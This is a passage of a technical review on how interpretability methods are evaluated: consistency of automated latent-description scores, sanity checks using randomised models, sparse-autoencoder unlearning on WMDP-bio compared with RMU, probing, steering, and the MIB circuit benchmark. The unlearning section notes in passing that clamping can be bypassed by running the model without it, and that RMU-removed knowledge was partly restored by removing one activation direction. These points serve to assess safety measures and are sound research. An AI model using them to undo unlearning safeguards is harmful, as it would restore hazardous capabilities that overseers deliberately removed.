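- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description.

They measured reliability by the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within each latent)

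The ICC is 1 if every latent keeps its score when the conditions change, and near 0 if a latent's score under one condition doesn't help predict its score under another. Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC below 0.5 poor. In each cell below, the first figure is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
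| Examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

In the simulation column, some latents score much better than others, and they still do when someone rewords the descriptions, so the judge isn't answering at random. But the differences disappear with a new draw of examples, even though each latent's examples always come from the 100 texts that activate it most strongly. A latent that looks easy to explain may have scored well only because of which examples were drawn.

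The results for text collections are harder to interpret, because a latent for computer code can't be expected to score well on Wikipedia. But the scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, both of which van der Ben and colleagues class as general web text. The ten latents with the best simulation scores on each overlapped only 0.68 times as much as chance would predict. Two random lists of ten from about 190 latents would share only half a latent on average, so this result doesn't show that the agreement is worse than chance, but it does mean that the lists are of little use for picking out the most interpretable latents.

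The paper's main comparison is between these choices and the design of the autoencoder. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the design for less than 7%. Design had its largest share, 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the text collection accounted for 50%. For every score on both models, the four sources of variation in the procedure together accounted for more of the variance than design did. Comparing the sum of four sources with one favours this result, but in the two cases above a single source accounted for more than design.

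This is a good reason not to compare scores from different papers unless they used the same procedure. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, because averages over many latents are much steadier than individual scores. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four text collections, and Chanin found only 0.5% noise when he repeated SAEBench's automated score on one autoencoder. But an average doesn't help someone who has to choose particular latents to steer a model or trace a circuit.

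The study used only one judge, and its estimated shares of variance are approximate because the researchers did not test every combination of conditions. Its printed prompt for simulation calls for one number per text, while OpenAI's method requires one per token, so the simulation results may not carry over to the original test. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with several draws of examples before interpreting the scores, and reporting the text collection, the explainer and at least one measure of stability.

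### Autoencoders with random parts

A repeatable score could still fail to show that an autoencoder has learned anything. Besides its tests on artificial data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with three deliberately handicapped kinds:

- a frozen decoder, where the latents' directions stay at their random starting values
- a frozen encoder, where the pattern that each latent responds to stays random and training adjusts only its threshold and direction
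- a soft-frozen decoder, where training can move the directions but must keep each one's cosine similarity to its random start at 0.8 or above.

The researchers scored 200 latents from each autoencoder. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each latent from up to 15 texts, and a separate copy used the description to predict the latent's activity on 50 texts that activated it and 50 random ones. The average score was 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version. On RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without changing others, the soft-frozen version matched or beat the fully trained one. Among JumpReLU autoencoders, the soft-frozen version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained one. The researchers conclude that these scores aren't enough to establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

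The soft-frozen directions are less random than they sound, though. At the limit, a direction can be

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random start and u is any direction at right angles to it. Training is free to choose u, so a latent can have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a feature it has learned. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When the directions really were fixed, performance was much worse. The variance explained fell to 58%, and RAVEL fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, not far above the 0.5 available for changing nothing.

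Freezing the decoder is also the wrong control for the interpretability score, because the score depends on when a latent is active, not on its direction. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and it was still trained. Freezing the encoder is a better control, and only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 when it was frozen. So the score did distinguish random activity patterns from learned ones, at least on average.

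Sparse probing was much worse at this. With a single latent, the frozen encoder scored 0.65, while the frozen decoder and the fully trained autoencoder both scored 0.70. According to the paper, some of the tens of thousands of latents in a dictionary will match a concept by chance.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead, then trained ordinary autoencoders on its activations. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network. They also used the Pythia models as they were before training. As a further control, they took the trained model and gave each token a new random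 vector every time it appeared.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then described 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models largely overlapped, while those for the noise control were near chance. Sixteen sample latents that Heap and colleagues print for the trained model average 0.85, compared with 0.51 for the first five from the noise control. Detection gave similar results, which is reassuring because fuzzing was unreliable in van der Ben and colleagues' tests.

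The gap between trained and randomised models was larger for small models. This fits a 2023 result from Anthropic, in which automated scores clearly separated a trained single-layer network from a random one.

The latents themselves suggest why a random network can score well. Many of them respond to a single token, such as "papers", "trainers" or "tasks". A network needs no training for this, because a token that enters with the same vector each time will leave similar traces in the activations. Heap and colleagues give a simplified mathematical version. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of many features, most of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

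Wx = (WD)z

The features have new directions, but z is unchanged, so they are as sparse as before and we can still look for them with an autoencoder. Real networks also have steps that this equation leaves out. In small experiments, passing data through a random two-layer network made the data easier to reconstruct with few latents, even when the input was pure noise. Heap and colleagues don't know how much each effect contributes in a full-sized model.

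They did find a difference that the score does not capture. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model this spread increased from layer to layer, while in the randomised models it stayed low. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. One such latent, in layer 20, responded to parts of people's surnames, including Dunham and Jolie, and scored 0.90.

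### What the random controls show

Heap and colleagues first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which readers could easily have taken as a criticism of autoencoders. The current title criticizes the metrics instead, and they say in the text that autoencoders may capture more from trained models than from random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* likewise presents its findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as "a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

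Similar scores are not enough to conclude that the features are meaningless, because two sets of latents can be equally easy to describe and still differ in what they represent, as the surname latent and the "papers" latent do. The artificial data in *Sanity Checks* are better evidence against the features, since most designs missed over 90% of the true features. But the result depends on the design. TopK recovered 43% of the features in the more realistic version of the data, and 99.9% when all features were equally common.

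The score is at least somewhat informative, because it fell to about chance when tokens had no consistent vectors and was much lower for most latents when the encoder was frozen. A more plausible explanation for Heap and colleagues' result is that the score picks up structure already present in the text. A latent in a random network that responds to "papers" should get a high score for the description "the word papers", because the description is true, but that score isn't evidence that the network has learned anything. This explanation doesn't account for the soft-frozen result, where the language model was fully trained and the autoencoder could still learn a lot.

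Making the judge agree more closely with people probably wouldn't solve the problem. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel checked an automated score for image models against the answers of about 30 people per unit in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The correlation was 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human answers allowed. But a person would also find the "papers" latent easy to understand, whether or not the network was trained.

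Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report scores for a randomised network alongside those for the trained one, and develop measures of how abstract the latents are. Their measure of spread across tokens is a start, but it can't establish abstraction on its own, because it was also high for the noise control, where the latents were active on many unrelated words.

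## Unlearning, classification and steering as practical tests

Most of the scores so far depend on some view of what makes a good latent or a good description. Researchers can avoid relying on such a view by testing an interpretability method on a practical task, such as stopping a model from answering questions about dangerous viruses. They can count how many of those questions the model still gets right, even if they disagree about what it means to understand a network. They can also compare the method with one that does the same task without explaining anything about the network.

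Researchers have tested autoencoders on **unlearning**, which means removing a chosen body of knowledge from a trained model while keeping its other abilities. They have also tested autoencoders on classifying texts and on steering what a model writes.

### How the unlearning score works

The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The score is a proxy for a model's hazardous knowledge. The biology part, WMDP-bio, has 1,273 questions. To check that a model has kept its other abilities, researchers use MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on many subjects.

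Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two small models from Google, Gemma-2b and the newer Gemma-2-2b. Their main method has four steps:

1. Collect a forget set, here texts related to bioweapons, and a retain set, here Wikipedia articles.
2. Run both sets through the model and the autoencoder, and record the fraction of tokens on which each latent is active.
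3. Discard any latent that is active on more than, say, 1% of tokens in the retain set. Rank the rest by how often they are active on the forget set, and keep the top 10 or 20.
4. When the model answers a question, clamp these latents: whenever one becomes active, replace its strength with a fixed negative number.

The clamp value has to be negative because removing a latent's contribution usually isn't enough. If a latent has a strength of 2, setting it to zero subtracts 2 times its direction from the activation, while clamping it to −20 subtracts 22 times its direction. Farrell and colleagues show the difference using a latent that responds to text about natural selection and a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. With the latent at zero, Gemma-2b still assigned a probability above 99% to the correct answer, A. Clamping it to −5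 changed little. Between −10 and −15, the model began to shift towards C, and at about −20 it assigned C a probability above 99%. Its accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions did not drop even at −30.

A model can get a question right by guessing, so Farrell and colleagues count only questions that the original model answers correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. For Gemma-2b, this leaves 172 of the 1,273 questions. They apply the same filter to MMLU questions from subjects they consider unrelated to biology: American history, geography, computer science and human ageing. The original model therefore starts at 100% on both sets.

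Karvonen and colleagues turned this procedure into SAEBench's unlearning score. They try 16 settings for each autoencoder, combining two retain-set thresholds, 10 or 20 latents, and four clamp strengths. They keep the settings that leave MMLU accuracy above 99% and report the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among them. The standard ReLU design did about as well as the other designs on this test, though it did badly on several of their other tests. They could use only WMDP-bio because Gemma-2-2B already did poorly on most other unlearning tests.

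### An example with guessing

Suppose a model answers 200 targeted questions and 300 general ones correctly in every order, and a researcher tries two clamp strengths.

| Clamp | Targeted questions right | General questions right |
|---|---|---|
| none | 200 of 200 (100%) | 300 of 300 (100%) |
| −50 | 80 of 200 (40%) | 298 of 300 (99.3%) |
| −200 | 56 of 200 (28%) | 285 of 300 (95%) |

The 40% score at −50 overstates how much of the targeted knowledge the model kept, because a model that had forgotten everything would still get about 25% by guessing. If the model knows k of the 200 questions and guesses the others, it should get k + (200 − k)/4 right. Setting this equal to 80 gives k = 40, so the model still knows 20% of the answers. The same calculation for −200 gives 8 questions, or 4%.

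Which clamp is better depends on the scoring rule. SAEBench excludes the clamp of −200 because general accuracy falls below 99%, so the autoencoder scores 40%. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) uses a different rule, called alignment. It corrects both accuracies for guessing, then multiplies the share of general knowledge kept by the share of targeted knowledge lost. Under this rule, the clamp of −50 scores 0.99 × 0.80, or 0.79, and the stronger clamp of −200 scores higher, at 0.93 × 0.96, or 0.90.

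### Comparison with methods that explain nothing

The main rival is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It fine-tunes the model so that text from the forget set produces activations pointing in a fixed random direction, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before. It works rather well, although researchers learn nothing about the model from it. Farrell and colleagues found that when clamping reduced WMDP-bio accuracy as much as RMU did, it damaged the model's MMLU answers more but disturbed its predictions on ordinary web text less. They concluded that either the autoencoders or the method of intervening would have to improve a lot.

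Later researchers mostly changed the intervention. A latent chosen for biology is sometimes active on harmless text, and clamping it there does damage. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, therefore measure the share of tokens in the whole input on which at least one chosen latent is active, and clamp only if that share is higher than in about 95% of the retain texts. Khoriaty and colleagues use the chosen latents to trigger the clamping of a different latent whose description mentions refusal. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, fine-tune the model itself so that the chosen latents are less active on the forget set.

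All three studies compared their method with RMU on versions of Gemma-2-2b. In the table, "knowledge left" is the WMDP-bio accuracy after unlearning, minus 25 points for guessing, divided by the same difference before unlearning.

| Study | Method | WMDP-bio, before and after | Knowledge left | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamed and colleagues | RMU | 100%, 50.0% | 33% | 100%, 99.5% |
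| | clamping as in Farrell and colleagues | 100%, 59.2% | 46% | 100%, 99.0% |
| | clamping flagged inputs only | 100%, 29.6% | 6% | 100%, 99.3% |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | RMU | 58.6%, 31.5% | 19% | 57.1%, 58.3% |
| | clamping a refusal latent | 58.6%, 27.2% | 6% | 57.1%, 53.5% |
| Ashuach and colleagues | RMU | 55.3%, 27.8% | 9% | 46.3%, 42.8% |
| | fine-tuning against latents | 55.3%, 29.7% | 15% | 46.3%, 46.3% |

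Farrell and colleagues' negative verdict no longer holds for this test. Muhamed and colleagues' method removed far more than RMU, with nearly the same side effects. In the third study, RMU removed slightly more, but the 1.9-point gap could easily be due to chance because the test used only about 640 questions. RMU also did more damage elsewhere.

Khoriaty and colleagues report a closer result, with their method beating RMU by 0.82 to 0.81 on their own alignment score. However, of the two settings in the table, only RMU's would pass SAEBench's 99% rule. They also used harmless biology texts to choose their latents, while RMU had only Wikipedia as its retain set. They acknowledge that this probably inflates their method's accuracy on subjects close to biology.

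RMU left between 9% and 33% of the knowledge in place, depending on the study. The studies used different versions of the model, different questions and different limits on the damage, so these figures can't be compared directly. But they show how much a claim to beat a baseline depends on how well someone tuned the baseline and where they set the limit.

### What happens to neighbouring knowledge

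Unlearning here is meant to remove dangerous knowledge about viruses without making the model useless to a biology student. But the tests by Farrell and colleagues, Muhamed and colleagues, and SAEBench don't include ordinary biology among the questions the model should still be able to answer. The closest topic they include is human ageing. A model that could no longer answer any biology question would therefore do extremely well on all three tests.

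One of Muhamed and colleagues' experiments suggests that the test requires little precision. They chose 20 latents by searching a public catalogue of latent descriptions for "Biology", without using any forget or retain texts. With a suitable clamping threshold, these latents still did better than RMU. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain useful information. But the latents were chosen for a connection with biology in general, not with weapons, and the score could not penalise that.

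Ashuach and colleagues included school and college biology questions in their tests. On Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on these questions fell from 55.3% to 48.8% with RMU but only to 54.5% with their own method. They also had a language model rate how fluently the unlearned model wrote about related topics, because some methods lower the test score by making the model write nonsense.

They then combined five measures into an overall score with the harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one of them is low. Their method scores higher overall than both rivals in all four comparisons. However, leaving the model alone sometimes scores better than unlearning, so the overall score isn't much use for deciding whether unlearning was worthwhile. On the cybersecurity questions, the untouched Gemma-2-2B scores 52.6, compared with 49.0 for their method and less for the others. The model originally got only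 33.9% of those questions right, so there was little knowledge to remove, and every method damaged something else. On biology, the untouched model scores 54.4, compared with 51.9 for RMU.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested unlearning when the knowledge to remove is very close to the knowledge to keep. They trained a model on the Harry Potter books and a fan encyclopedia about them, then tried to remove only its knowledge of the books. With their method, the model's score on questions about the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score on the encyclopedia rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. RMU hardly changed either score. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, removed nearly all knowledge of both.

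### Why a low score need not mean the knowledge is gone

In the same Harry Potter experiment, the model could answer almost no questions about the books, but its score for reproducing their text word for word fell only from 15.8 to 8.7. A set of questions measures only whether a model gives the information when asked in one particular way, so a model that fails them may still have the information.

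Clamping leaves the weights unchanged, so the knowledge certainly remains, as Farrell and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the clamp and get the original answers. Clamping may be adequate for a company that keeps its weights private and lets people use the model only through its own servers, but it doesn't protect a model that anyone can download.

Changing a model's weights doesn't prove that knowledge has been removed either. Farrell and colleagues cite an experiment by Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai, who restored a significant part of the missing knowledge in a model unlearned with RMU by removing a single direction from its activations. RMU seems to work partly by detecting dangerous questions and then swamping the activations with a large vector.

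Wrong answers can help show whether a model has forgotten a subject. A model that had forgotten it would guess and be right about a quarter of the time. The clamped Gemma-2b was instead more than 99% confident of a wrong answer to the bat question. After unlearning with RMU, Gemma-2b chose option A on 62% of the questions. A model that always chose A would also score about 25%, whatever it knew.

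In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) train a simple classifier on autoencoder latents to recognise when a model is dealing with the forbidden subject. When the classifier is triggered, the system replaces the model's answer with "I don't know". Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from about 33% to exactly 0% on two small models, while MMLU accuracy fell by 0.5 points on one and 1.4 on the other. No weight-changing method they tested got below 25%, which is what a model that knew nothing would score on average by guessing among the four options. The system scores lower than that because "I don't know" is never one of the options, so its score measures how reliably it refuses to answer.

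Another of their tests, which uses facts about fictional authors, makes this clearer. Because the facts are invented, researchers can train a second model that has never seen them and use it as ground truth for forgetting. For overlap with the correct answers, the original model scored 37.1% and the model that never saw the facts scored 34.4%. Li and colleagues' system overshot that target, scoring 28.6%. Another measure tests statistically whether a model's answers resemble those of the model that never saw the facts, with 100% as the ideal. Their system scored 0.01%, the lowest of any unlearning method in the comparison, though the best scored only 3.7%.

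Researchers also try to bring the knowledge back by further training. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the WMDP-bio questions. RMU's protection disappeared quickly. Their own clamp lasted longer, but when they added it to an otherwise unprotected model, the model's score still rose gradually. This shows that the protection wears off, but not that the old knowledge had survived, because the models were trained on the same questions used to test them. Testing whether it had survived would require training on some of the facts and asking about others.

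The test can also err in the other direction. In WMDP-bio the longest option is correct 42% of the time, and options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. Farrell and colleagues found that Gemma-2b could answer 39 of its 172 questions from the options alone, in every order. If the model lost its knowledge of biology but could still answer those 39, and guessed at the other 133, it would get about 72 right, or 42%. This figure is rough, because its success on the 39 may depend partly on knowing some biology. Still, a result near 25% could mean that the intervention has damaged both the model's knowledge of biology and its ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

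### Classification against a plain probe

In classification, the autoencoder is compared with logistic regression, which needs little compute and works well, whereas the alternative methods in the unlearning tests are complicated and somewhat unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compares probes trained on autoencoder latents with ordinary probes trained on the model's raw activations, using 113 datasets. The tests included conditions where a ready-made dictionary of concepts ought to help, such as very few training examples or many wrong labels. The latents did better on some datasets, but adding latent-based probes to the available methods gave no consistent advantage over using ordinary probes alone.

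This is consistent with SAEBench, where every autoencoder beat a probe on raw activations, because that probe could use only one coordinate of the activation. A single latent is much more informative than a single coordinate. But logistic regression can use all the coordinates at once and learns from the labels which combination matters, so someone who just wants an accurate classifier has no reason to limit the probe to one coordinate.

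Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result in 2025 when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were missing from the training data. A probe built from latents did worse on new cases than an ordinary probe, though it should have done better if latents correspond to real concepts.

These results also affect how to interpret the best unlearning scores. Li and colleagues' system is essentially a classifier followed by a refusal, yet the methods it beats in their main comparison all change the model's weights. The comparison omits the obvious baseline, an ordinary probe on the raw activations with the same refusal attached. The result is therefore strong evidence for detecting a subject and refusing to discuss it, but not for using an autoencoder to detect it.

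The datasets from the probing study are also the basis of sae-probes, which held up best in Chanin's audit. A task can be a good way to compare autoencoders even if they have no clear advantage over a simple method on it.

### Steering against a prompt

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, to push the text towards some concept. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) provides a benchmark for this. The model receives an ordinary request, and the steering method has to bring in a given concept without spoiling the answer. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the request and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 2, 2 and 0 scores zero, while one rated 1, 1 and 2 scores 1.2. This prevents a method from winning by just repeating the concept.

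Autoencoders did badly. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. The autoencoders' latents also did worse than a simple direction, computed as the average activation on texts that express the concept minus the average on texts that don't.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*, arguing that the original comparison was not entirely fair to autoencoders. They select and label the latents with their own supervised procedure. With these latents, autoencoders come close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. A poor steering score can therefore result from a poor choice of latent rather than a poor dictionary.

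However, this rebuttal weakens one argument for autoencoders, which is that they find directions without labelled examples. If researchers need such examples to find the right latent, they could use them to compute a direction or train a probe instead. Jørgensen and Hansen also report a result more encouraging for interpretability. When they used only the parts of their procedure based on interpreting latents, the latents it chose still had a surprisingly strong effect matching their labels. They also found that steering may not need very sparse autoencoders, contrary to earlier work.

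### Winning without explaining anything

The usual objection to all these tests is that they reward control over a model, which doesn't require insight into it. RMU, for years the leading unlearning method, works by pushing activations in a random direction. Prompting can also steer a model very well, even when the person writing the prompt knows nothing about the model's internals.

An autoencoder can also score well this way. Farrell and colleagues tested whether it mattered which latent they clamped, or only when they clamped it. They kept their chosen latents as triggers, but whenever one became active, they clamped a randomly chosen latent instead. This made unlearning much worse on Gemma-2-2b, so the directions of the chosen latents mattered there. On Gemma-2b, unlearning worked just as well as before, because the latents were useful only for recognising biology, and almost any sufficiently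 large disturbance would then spoil the answer. These two cases can't be told apart from the unlearning score alone.

Li and colleagues found that their classifier was partly right for the wrong reasons. They traced some of its false alarms to a latent that is active on confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which are common in the forget set but have nothing to do with cybersecurity. A classifier that relies on this latent could score well as long as the test examples have the same style as the training examples. Li and colleagues could discover the fault only because the classifier used latents that a person can look up, which was useful but added nothing to its score.

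Defenders of practical tests, including DeepMind's team, can reply that real understanding ought to make a difference to something eventually. This is persuasive as a general principle, but it leaves open which task should reveal the difference, or when. Autoencoders are the wrong tool today for spotting harmful prompts, since a linear probe does it better. But the probe was trained on labelled examples of harmful prompts, so its win doesn't show that the autoencoders' latents are meaningless.

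A fairer test of insight would be a task for which nobody has such examples, so that researchers have to rely on what a method reveals about the model. Muhamed and colleagues' experiment with latents chosen by their descriptions comes fairly close. But biology questions are full of biological words, so a program that clamped the latents whenever the input contained enough of those words might have done equally well. Comparing the two would help show whether the autoencoder revealed anything about the model that the wording of the questions didn't.

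## A leaderboard for locating causes inside models

Clamping a few latents can make a model fail biology questions, but researchers may still not know how the model used to answer them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests methods for finding the parts of a model responsible for its answers. It is the closest thing in the field to GLUE, with fixed tasks, fixed models, private test examples and a public leaderboard for each of its two tracks. In the circuit track, methods have to find the components and connections that produce a behaviour. In the causal-variable track, they have to find where a model holds one intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in a sum.

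Mueller and colleagues designed MIB to favour methods that locate causes precisely and concisely. Both tracks start from a behaviour the organisers chose, so researchers cannot enter work that explores a network without a hypothesis, an approach Olah and Jermyn recommend for a young field.

### Tasks, models and entries

| Task | Example | Private test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | 1,000 |
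| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | 1,000 additions, 1,000 subtractions |
| Multiple choice | A box is brown. Which of four options is its colour? | 50 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) | a school science question with four options | 1,188 easy, 586 hard |

Mueller and colleagues chose the first two tasks because interpretability researchers had studied them extensively, and the other two because researchers had not. Four of the five models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The organisers use a model on a task only if it gets at least 75% of the answers right, since there is little point in looking for the mechanism behind an ability the model lacks. The fifth model, InterpBench, appears only in the circuit track and contains a circuit that researchers trained into it.

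MIB's entrants upload their findings about the models, rather than answers as in GLUE. For the circuit track, they submit either an importance score for every component or connection, or a list of the ones to keep at each of nine circuit sizes. The organisers then test the circuits on the private examples. The private Mary-and-John sentences use names and objects that don't occur in the public data, so a circuit that works only for familiar names should do worse.

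### Faithfulness as a number

To test a circuit, the organisers leave its connections unchanged and set every other connection to the value it takes on a counterfactual input, which is a second sentence with a different right answer. For the Mary-and-John sentence, this could be the one where Mary gives the apple. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should still answer "Mary".

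The score uses logits, the raw numbers that a network assigns to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Let m be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a report on a competition that used MIB, give the formula for **faithfulness**, which can be written as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

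Suppose "Mary" leads by 3 in the full model. The empty circuit has every connection replaced, so the network effectively runs on the second sentence, and "John" leads by about 3. A circuit in which "Mary" leads by 2.4 has a faithfulness of (2.4 + 3) / (3 + 3), or 0.9. A score of 0.5 can mean that the circuit gives the two names equal logits.

Entrants can also submit circuits made of whole components or single neurons, which the organisers convert to a number of connections. Keeping a component counts as keeping all its outgoing connections. If a component has 768 neurons and 100 outgoing connections, keeping 192 of the neurons counts as 25 connections. This puts every circuit on the same scale, but a whole component can count as many connections, so a method that can keep only 1% of the connections may have room for very few components.

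### Why one notion became two scores

Faithfulness is a score for a single circuit, but the benchmark is meant to grade methods that can produce circuits of any size. The organisers therefore test circuits containing at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model, plot faithfulness against size, and measure an area on the plot.

They had to decide which area to use because faithfulness can exceed 1. The circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small includes "negative name-mover" heads, which lower the score of the right name. A circuit without them could make "Mary" lead by 6 instead of 3, for a faithfulness of 1.5. Mueller and colleagues observe that some people want a circuit to be the part of the network that does the task well, and for them 1.5 is an excellent result. Others want the smallest part that behaves like the whole model, including its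 failures, and for them 1.5 is as wrong as 0.5.

The benchmark therefore has two scores. The **integrated circuit performance ratio** (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The **integrated circuit-model distance** (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and zero is best. The table shows faithfulness at a few circuit sizes for two hypothetical methods.

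| Share of connections kept | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **CPR** | **0.91** | **1.23** |
| **CMD** | **0.09** | **0.33** |

Straight lines between neighbouring points divide each area into strips, and the area of each strip is its width times its average height. For method A's CPR, the four strips are 0.1 × 0.4, 0.1 × 0.85, 0.3 × 0.95 and 0.5 × 1, which add up to 0.91. The calculation for its CMD uses the distance from 1 as the height. Method B scores better on CPR, and method A scores better on CMD.

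Half of the width lies between 50% and 100%, and another 30% lies between 20% and 50%. The small circuits that a person might be able to study therefore have very little effect on either score. Suppose a method's circuits reproduce none of the model's behavior with 2% of the connections or fewer, and all of it with 5% or more. The method's CMD would be about 0.035, which looks nearly perfect compared with the scores on the real leaderboard.

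### Results for circuits

The most direct way to score a connection is to replace its value and run the model again. This takes a separate run for every connection, and even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together. It measures how steeply the output changes with small changes in each connection's value, then multiplies that slope by the difference in value between the two inputs.

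The estimate can be badly wrong when the output doesn't change in a straight line. If the output is a² and a goes from 0 to 1, the slope at the start is 0, so the estimated effect is 0, although the true effect is 1. A refinement called EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) averages the slope at several points along the way. At 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the slopes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which average to the correct value of 1.

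The table compares EAP and EAP-IG with random circuits and three entries from the BlackboxNLP competition, held at a 2025 workshop on analysing language models. All figures come from the private Mary-and-John test.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CPR, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | – | 0.72 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG, varying the input | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
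| Combined methods | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Improved selection | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

EAP-IG is clearly much better than chance, but random circuits are a weak baseline. If a method's circuits reproduced nothing at any of the nine sizes, and the curve then rose in a straight line to 1 for the full model, its CMD would be 0.5 + 0.25, or 0.75. Random circuits on GPT-2 score exactly 0.75. They seem to fail completely even with half the connections, so beating them shows only that a method has found something relevant.

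The table also implies that CPR and CMD describe different circuits. EAP-IG's CPR of 1.85 on GPT-2 means that faithfulness averages about 1.85 across circuit sizes. CMD measures the average distance of faithfulness from 1, so on the same circuits it would be at least about 0.85, but it is 0.03. The organisers must therefore have built two sets of circuits from the same importance scores. Presumably they kept the connections that most help the right answer for CPR, and those with the largest effect in either direction for CMD. A researcher who wants a circuit to inspect would still have to choose between the two sets.

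In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues combined existing methods. Their best entry averages the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a slower pruning method that starts from EAP-IG's scores. It has the highest CPR in the table on both models, but its CMD is no better than that of EAP-IG alone.

A team led by Yaniv Nikankin kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they selected connections. They noticed that a connection could seem to help the right answer in one sample of sentences and hinder it in another, so they drew many samples from the training data and discarded connections whose effect kept changing sign. They also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for the most helpful connections, and chose the circuit as a whole by integer programming, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices. Arad and colleagues suggest that discarding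 inconsistent connections makes a circuit behave more like the full model, which would fit the team's good CMD scores. But the team did worse than plain EAP on multiple choice with Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 compared to 0.09.

In another *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues score entire paths from the input to the output instead of single connections. Ablating a connection interferes with every path that shares it, whereas their method changes one path at a time. On the same task, the method was among the best on GPT-2 but did poorly on Qwen-2.5.

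Arad and colleagues concluded that there was "no clear winner" and that the best method seemed to depend on the metric. A GLUE-style average would not have settled which method was best, because the combined method has scores for only three of the 11 pairs of model and task, and the improved selection has scores for nine. They also did not measure each method's running time, which matters especially for combined methods because they have to run all their component methods first.

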